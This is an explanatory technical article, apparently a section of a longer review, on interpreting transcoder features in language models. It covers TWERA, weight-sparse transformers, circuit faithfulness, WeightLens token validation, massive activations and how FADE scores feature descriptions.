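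| Earlier feature | Virtual weight | Average activation when the later feature fires | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, never active with the later feature | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Q, usually active with it | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| R, active on almost all text | 0.02 | 100 | 2 |

P is a clear case of interference, and TWERA removes it. TWERA also correctly ranks Q above P, but it ranks R first, despite R's tiny connection, because R is so active everywhere. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had large TWERA values, so the method removes noise but also makes many very weak connections look important.

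TWERA also handles inhibition badly. The more effectively an earlier feature suppresses a later one, the less likely TWERA is to show the connection. If the two are never active together, the fraction is zero and the connection disappears from the results.

For the feature that names a game, the new ranking was nonetheless much easier to interpret. It kept connections to another feature for naming games and to a feature for ultimate frisbee, and dropped many unrelated ones. This is a single feature chosen as an illustration, and the researchers themselves judged what was interpretable.

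Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that TWERA values often differ substantially from the raw weights, which makes the method sensitive to the dataset used for the averages. The difference alone is a weak objection, because any method that removes interference has to change the ranking. The dependence on data is a stronger objection. A feature for legal terms would have different strongest connections if the researchers averaged over contracts instead of news reports, and a connection used only in rare situations could disappear.

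The dependence is clearest when the earlier feature is a token, with an activation of 1 or 0. The fraction is then the share of the later feature's total activation that occurs on that token, and the token's TWERA is that share times its score in the embedding projection. A token such as "Penh", on which L20F8684 doesn't fire, would have a TWERA of zero and disappear from the list. But the shares alone summarize where the feature fires, and the weight-based reading was meant to avoid relying on that information.

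Effectiveness also depends on data, because it too averages over text. In the one-layer model, Turner and colleagues found it quantitatively similar to a modified form of expected attribution, which supports using the attribution measure, since it takes less compute. Both measures need data because a weight is interference if it doesn't help on the texts the model handles, and the weights alone don't contain that information.

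Using data to choose features, while leaving connection strengths unchanged, avoids some of TWERA's distortions. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 two-digit addition prompts, kept only features active on at least ten of them, and read the unmodified virtual weights among those features. Most of the connections made sense. For instance, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feed features for sums ending in 5. This works because addition is a small domain with a known answer. Outside it, the team found most global connections difficult to understand, partly because virtual weights also leave out everything that travels through attention.

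### Training models with mostly zero weights

A different approach is to prevent interference during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. They gradually lowered the number of entries kept, and in the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The limit also applies to the embedding matrix.

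In a model whose weights are mostly zero, a token's projection score for a neuron can be exactly zero, whereas in an ordinary model every token has some nonzero score for every neuron. Suppose the residual stream has 2,000 dimensions, the token's embedding is nonzero in 3 of them, and the neuron reads from 3. If the dimensions are chosen at random, the embedding and the neuron have a dimension in common less than 0.5% of the time, and otherwise the score is zero.

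To test whether the sparse models are easier to interpret, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each one, they searched for the smallest part of the model (the circuit) that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average activation. At the same overall prediction quality, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model.

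The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries the type of the opening quote to the end of the string. The four main components have 41 connections in total, of which the circuit uses 9, so the researchers think they could have found it from the weights without any task data. They are less hopeful about a circuit that counts nested brackets, whose components have about 1,500 connections.

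The bracket circuit did allow predictions about unseen inputs. It estimates nesting depth by averaging over the preceding text, so an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should distort the estimate, and a very long list should dilute the signal. Both kinds of input made the full model choose the wrong closing brackets.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers say such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable is still difficult. To apply the idea to existing models, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the quote type represented in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the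 ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. They call these results preliminary.

Training can also make the dictionary sparse instead of the model. Turner and colleagues describe cross-layer transcoders that switch off most virtual weights during training, so each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. This leaves the original model unchanged, but the transcoder might compute the same output differently from the model.

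*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) shows that small circuits can mislead in this way too. Drori trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits, though the advantage was slight on one of three tasks. He then ran the circuit search on a nonsensical task, continuing a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, while the sensible version, with "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes. The search can therefore find a circuit for a task the model never performed.

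In other cases, the circuit worked differently from the model it came from. One attention head focused on a person's name in the full model but spread its attention evenly in the circuit. Some nodes also responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model.

Drori's strongest test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". He searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. In these sentences, a circuit can choose the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender. The full model got 81% of the same-gender sentences right, but many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that got almost none of them right.

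Drori blames the search for circuits and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. His searches also set unused nodes to zero, and he thinks setting them to their average might have given more faithful circuits, although they would have been larger. He proposes designing a search that passes a test of faithfulness, then checking whether sparse models still have the smaller circuits.

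## How candidate tokens are checked, and what the checks find

A direct way to check whether a token triggers a feature is to give the model that token and see whether the feature fires. WeightLens, a method from Golimblevskaia and colleagues, reads candidate tokens from the weights and finally discards those that fail this test. It needs no collection of texts and no second language model to write the descriptions.

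### WeightLens step by step

WeightLens works through a model's transcoders from the first layer to the last. For each feature, it does the following:

1. Compute the embedding projection and keep the tokens whose z-scores exceed the model's cut-off. These are candidate triggers. Do the same with the unembedding projection to get the tokens that the feature promotes.
2. For each earlier layer, compute the virtual weights from that layer's features to the current one and keep those with a z-score above 3. Add the tokens already validated for these earlier features to the candidates.
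3. Run each candidate through the model on its own, and keep it only if the feature fires.
4. Reduce the surviving words to their dictionary forms, so that different forms of one word become a single entry.

For L20F8684, the feature for "all", the second step adds "All", "all" and "ALL" from L18F8684. The third step removes the unrelated names at the top of L20F8684's own embedding projection.

The promoted tokens are optional in the description because the researchers have no comparable way to validate them. The second step relies on virtual weights, which also ties WeightLens to transcoders.

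Golimblevskaia and colleagues base the method on the assumption that a connection in the weights is meaningful only if it is strong enough to be a statistical outlier. They also assume that if the weights strongly support a token, and the token reflects what the feature really does, the feature will fire on it in any context or in none.

Assuming that only outlier weights matter is a weak filter. If the virtual weights from an earlier layer with 16,384 unrelated features followed a Gaussian distribution, about 22 of them would have z-scores above 3. A feature in layer 21 would then have about 460 chance connections to earlier features, many of which would contribute candidate tokens. The assumption can also exclude real connections, because a small weight may matter if its source feature is often active.

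Step 3 tests whether a token activates the feature without any context, which is only half of the assumption about context. It doesn't test whether the token still activates the feature in ordinary text, where a negative contribution from attention can keep the feature from activating.

### How many features keep a token

Golimblevskaia and colleagues obtained validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share is high in the early layers, drops sharply in the middle, and partly recovers towards the end. GPT-2 shows no such drop, and the researchers think RoPE is the likely reason for the difference.

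The middle layers are hard to describe by other methods too. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) described ordinary MLP neurons in four layers of Gemma 2 2B using the texts that activate them. The descriptions scored worst at matching the activations in layer 12, and a manual inspection of 50 features from that layer found many that respond to several unrelated things. So the dip can't come only from reading weights or from the transcoders, though these results don't show whether RoPE causes it.

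Some of the coverage may be accidental. Of the 16,384 transcoder features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B, about 70 are active on an average token in layer 7, 6 in layer 12 and 13 in layer 21. A feature chosen at random in layer 7 therefore fires on about 0.4% of tokens. If a third of a feature's chance connections each supplied one irrelevant token, the feature would have about 50 such candidates in layer 7, 87 in layer 12 and 150 in layer 21. The probability that it fires on at least one of them is roughly 19% in layer 7, 3% in layer 12 and 11% in layer 21.

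These figures assume that all features are equally active. In practice a few features account for much of the activity, so the share of features with an accidental token is probably lower. Features in a dense layer still pass the check more easily than features in a sparse one, which could explain part of the difference between layers 7 and 12. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the poor quality of the descriptions in layers 0 and 7 to dense activity.

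### What the check removes, and what it wrongly drops

L21F199 fires mainly on mentions of insects that live on plants, especially their larvae. One of its strongest connections is to a feature for questions and FAQ pages, and several others are to features whose token lists mix related and unrelated words. A researcher couldn't tell from the connections alone which words belong, so the check drops every token on which L21F199 doesn't fire.

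Later features inherit the tokens that pass the check. If the FAQ tokens stayed on L21F199's list, any layer-22 feature strongly connected to it would receive them too, and the errors would accumulate from layer to layer.

The check can also discard the right tokens. L3F9607 fires on code that draws plots with matplotlib, a Python graphics library. "Plots" and "plotted" become candidates because L3F9607 has a strong connection from L2F13784, which fires on those words. But L3F9607 does not fire on either word alone, so the check removes both. It keeps "receptor", which scores highly in the embedding projection and activates the feature on its own. "Receptor" is a real trigger, since it appears often in the texts on which the feature fires most strongly.

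A language model wrote this feature's Neuronpedia description, "snippets of python code using matplotlib", from texts that activate the feature. That description leaves out "receptor", and the WeightLens description leaves out the plotting code, so each covers about half of what the feature does.

The loss of "plots" can spread to later features, as an error can. A later feature that takes input from L3F9607 inherits "receptor" but nothing about plotting, even if the later feature is active only in code. It may still receive "plots" directly from L2F13784, but only if that connection is also an outlier.

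### Why a token on its own is an unusual input

A real trigger could fail the test at the first position of a text, because the residual stream's norm is usually much larger there. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that it is generally more than ten times as large as at other positions, except in the early layers and the final layer of GPT-2 small. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 Medium the first-position norm grows from about 500 to 3,600, mostly because of attention in layer 3. Normalization divides by this norm, so where it is ten times as large, a token's embedding contributes about a tenth as much to a feature.

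A bigger problem is that the first position may stop carrying information about the token. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced these extreme values, called massive activations, in Qwen3-4B and found that the stream at the first position grows suddenly at layer 7 and then points in nearly the same direction whatever the text. A feature in a later layer would receive almost the same input from "plots" as from "Penh", so it would probably fire on both or neither. Either way, the test would reveal nothing about the token.

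Many models begin each text with a special start marker, and placing it before the token usually helps. *House of Cards* (2024) shows that in Llama-2-7B, the opening word "Summer" produces massive activations when nothing precedes it, but with a start marker in front, they appear on the marker instead. TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, adds a start marker by default, even for models trained without one. The notes in its *HookedTransformer.py* file explain that attention heads tend to attend to the first position when they have nothing more relevant to attend to.

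*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found massive activations in Gemma 2 2B only when the start marker was present, but leaving the marker out made the model's predictions worse. Lieberum and colleagues excluded activations at the marker itself when they trained the Gemma Scope dictionaries. A token that follows a marker therefore resembles the dictionaries' training data more closely than a token with nothing before it.

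The size of the effect varies greatly between models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how much of the variation among activation vectors lies along a single direction. In GPT-2 the share is 96.7%, and it falls to 3.9% when the first position is removed. In Gemma 2 2B without a start marker, it is about 9% with or without the first position. In Llama-3.1-8B without a start marker, it falls only from 98% to 91%, so removing or protecting the first position doesn't solve the problem in that model.

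A candidate token tested alone after a start marker can attend only to the marker and itself. Suppose an attention head spreads its attention evenly across positions, and the token would contribute 10 to the feature if it received all of the attention. In the test, the token gets half and contributes 5. In a text where it follows the marker and 30 other tokens, it gets 1/32 and contributes about 0.3. So the feature could fire on the token in the test but almost never in ordinary text.

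The test also counts any activation, however weak, so a feature that reaches 60 on its typical inputs passes even if it reaches only 0.2 on a lone token. One feature that Puri and colleagues examined reacts strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words. "Each" would pass a single-token test but would describe only a small part of the feature's behaviour.

Features that need context, such as L12F619, fail no matter how good the test is. For them, finding no validated tokens is the correct result, but it looks the same as when the test wrongly removed "plots".

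### Testing more tokens, in more contexts

One alternative is to skip the weights and run every vocabulary token through the model alone, as Dooms and Wilhelm did for GPT-2 small. Golimblevskaia and colleagues needed about 5 hours on one high-end GPU to run Gemma 2 2B on 24 million tokens and store the activations of all its transcoder features. At that rate, running all 256,000 vocabulary tokens, each after a start marker, would take about six minutes, or somewhat longer because GPUs handle very short inputs less efficiently. This would find every token that activates any feature when run alone, including tokens whose scores fall below the cut-offs.

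Using the weights to find triggers therefore saves very little compute. The weights are useful because they show whether a token reaches the feature directly or through an earlier feature, which the activations alone do not reveal. Testing every token in isolation would also provide a control that testing only the candidates lacks. If a feature fires on 5% of all tokens in isolation, its firing on one of 50 candidates is no evidence that the weights identified anything.

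Testing tokens in context takes more compute but is still feasible. Placing every token at the end of 20 neutral passages of ten tokens each would mean processing about 51 million tokens, or 11 GPU-hours at the same rate. This would measure the share of passages in which the feature fires on each token, rather than giving a single yes or no. It would reveal tokens that trigger the feature only in isolation, but "plots" would still fail because L3F9607 needs surrounding code to fire.

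Of these tests, only running the model on real text is likely to supply the right context without the researcher having to construct it. With stored activations, a researcher can compute how often the feature fires when the token appears, and what share of the feature's activations fall on that token. Suppose L3F9607 fired on 90% of the occurrences of "receptor", and these made up 30% of its activations. "Receptor" would then be a reliable trigger but an incomplete description. If it fired on only 5% of the occurrences of "plots", but these made up 20% of its activations, "plots" would be a frequent trigger that depends on context. A single-token test can't distinguish "receptor" from a complete description, or "plots" from a spurious token.

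But this test still depends on a dataset. A token that occurs once per million tokens would appear only about 24 times in 24 million, and some candidates are rarer.

### Four scores for a description

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared WeightLens with methods that use activations by scoring the descriptions with FADE, which Puri and colleagues designed to separate four ways a description can fail. Each score runs from 0 to 1.

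- Clarity measures whether the description is precise enough to produce activating text. A language model writes texts based on the description, and FADE compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on random natural texts.
- Responsiveness measures whether natural texts that match the description activate the feature more strongly. A language model rates each text as not expressing the concept, partly expressing it or clearly expressing it, and FADE discards the partial matches.
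- Purity uses the same ratings to measure whether the strongest activations occur only on matching texts.
- Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

Clarity and responsiveness use the Gini coefficient, $|2q-1|$, where $q$ is the share of pairs in which a text with the concept activates the feature more than a text without it. Purity is the average precision. With the texts ranked from highest to lowest activation, each matching text is assigned the share of texts up to and including it that match, and purity is the average of these shares.

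A description that misses a group of strong triggers can score well on responsiveness and badly on purity. Suppose the description is "receptor", and ten of 100 texts are about receptors. Five snippets of plotting code activate the feature more strongly than any of the ten, and the other 85 texts activate it less than any of them. The receptor text has the higher activation in 850 of the 900 pairs, so $q \approx 0.944$ and responsiveness is 0.89. But the receptor texts rank sixth to fifteenth, so the average precision is only 0.48.

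For faithfulness, the researchers scale the feature's activation by several factors and record the share of outputs that express the concept. If the share is $R_0$ with the feature switched off and $R_{\max}$ at the best factor, the score is

$$\frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\;0)}{1-R_0}$$

If the concept appears in 5% of outputs with the feature off and 24% at the best setting, faithfulness is $0.19/0.95 = 0.2$. The score can't detect a feature that suppresses a concept.

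All four scores depend on a language model's judgement. Puri and colleagues compared cheaper models with GPT-4o, which they treated as the standard. GPT-4o mini agreed with it on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as unrelated to the description, 79% of the clear matches and 45% of the partial ones. Discarding partial matches removes the least reliable ratings, but it also removes more texts than remain as positive examples, since GPT-4o rated 24,766 texts as partial and 19,716 as clear. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes features in a structured language, uses the same four scores and also discards partial matches.

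### Weight-based and activation-based descriptions compared

Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored about 250 features per layer in ten layers of Gemma 2 2B. They compared WeightLens's descriptions with those on Neuronpedia and those from MaxAct*, a method from the FADE paper that shows an explainer model 15 texts drawn from the 1,000 that activate a feature most strongly. The table gives averages over the ten layers.

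| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens, validated tokens only | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| WeightLens, with promoted tokens | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| WeightLens, with promoted tokens, rewritten by a language model | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| MaxAct* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

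WeightLens has the highest clarity in every layer, partly because of how the comparison is designed. The comparison uses features that passed the single-token check, so researchers have already confirmed that the listed words activate the feature. A language model given those words will probably write sentences containing them, and those sentences will usually activate the feature too.

The responsiveness results are closer. WeightLens is behind MaxAct* in layers 0, 4, 7 and 10 and ahead from layer 12 on. Its purity is lower in all ten layers, by 0.26 in layer 10 but only 0.03 in layer 15. The researchers conclude that many features with validated tokens also respond to contexts that WeightLens doesn't find, as L3F9607 does.

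Adding promoted tokens lowers clarity in every layer, which fits the evidence that the unembedding projection is a poor guide to which tokens trigger a feature. In the FADE paper's own comparison, on SAE features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, descriptions from the unembedding projection had the lowest clarity of four methods (0.38, against 0.57 for MaxAct*) but the highest faithfulness (0.29, against 0.21).

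All the methods score equally badly on faithfulness, at about 0.04, so these scores are little help in judging any of the descriptions. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that transcoder features for similar concepts are spread over many layers, so changing one of them rarely changes the output much. They propose changing whole circuits instead.

Neuronpedia's activation-based descriptions also score poorly on features for which WeightLens finds no tokens. The difference between these features and those with tokens was clearest in layer 21. The researchers conclude from this comparison that most interpretable features are token-based. But a low score can also mean that the method failed to describe an interpretable feature. For example, only attribution revealed the pattern of L12F619.

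### Adding validated tokens to attribution

Golimblevskaia and colleagues also combined WeightLens with CircuitLens, their attribution method. The explainer model receives a feature's validated tokens and cluster descriptions and must include both in its final description. The averages below cover the same ten layers.

| Method | Text used | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
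| CircuitLens | 24 million tokens | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| CircuitLens with WeightLens | 24 million tokens | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| CircuitLens | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| MaxAct* | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The validated tokens improve all three scores on the small dataset, and the combination beats MaxAct* on clarity with about 1% of the text, but it remains well behind on responsiveness and purity. The larger dataset helps CircuitLens more than the tokens do, although the large-dataset version also samples from the strongest activations, while the small-dataset version samples from the whole range.

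The averages probably overstate how much the tokens help for a typical feature. In layers 4, 10, 15 and 23, the scores of Neuronpedia and MaxAct* are within 0.01 of those in the WeightLens comparison, but in the other six layers they are lower. This is most likely because the researchers scored only features with validated tokens in those four layers and a broader sample in the rest. Adding tokens raises clarity by an average of 0.13 in the four layers and 0.04 in the other six. In layers 12 and 18, it makes almost no difference.

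Finding the candidate tokens adds almost no compute. Multiplying every encoder vector in one Gemma layer by the embedding matrix takes about $10^{13}$ multiplications, which a modern GPU completes in seconds, while CircuitLens needs hours of GPU time for every 1,000 features. Following five generated tokens instead of one adds about 4 hours, and in layer 0, going beyond the first token brought in only 1.4% more samples.

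### What a dataset leaves out

Activation-based descriptions can be wrong too, because they depend on which texts the researchers chose. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point to earlier work in which different datasets led to inconsistent descriptions of the same feature. They add that the texts needed to explain a feature may not be public, since developers rarely release their training data.

An explainer model that receives only the strongest examples can miss part of a feature, even when the dataset is large. If one kind of text produces most of the strong activations, other kinds may not appear among the 15 texts. Golimblevskaia and colleagues observe that such methods almost always recover only the dominant concept, and which concept that is depends on the mix of texts in the dataset. With more biology papers and less code in the dataset, Neuronpedia's description of L3F9607 might have mentioned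 receptors and omitted matplotlib.

Data preparation also removes evidence of what triggers a feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues split their texts into single sentences, discarded the shortest and longest 5%, and removed sentences that contained only numbers or special characters. A feature that depends on an earlier sentence can't fire normally on such data, and a feature for tables of numbers would hardly fire at all.

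The scores don't reflect these gaps, because the evaluation texts come from the same collection and went through the same filters. A MaxAct* description can miss everything the filters removed without scoring lower. WeightLens doesn't use the collection to find tokens, so it may identify triggers that never occur in the evaluation texts, but these don't raise its responsiveness or purity scores.
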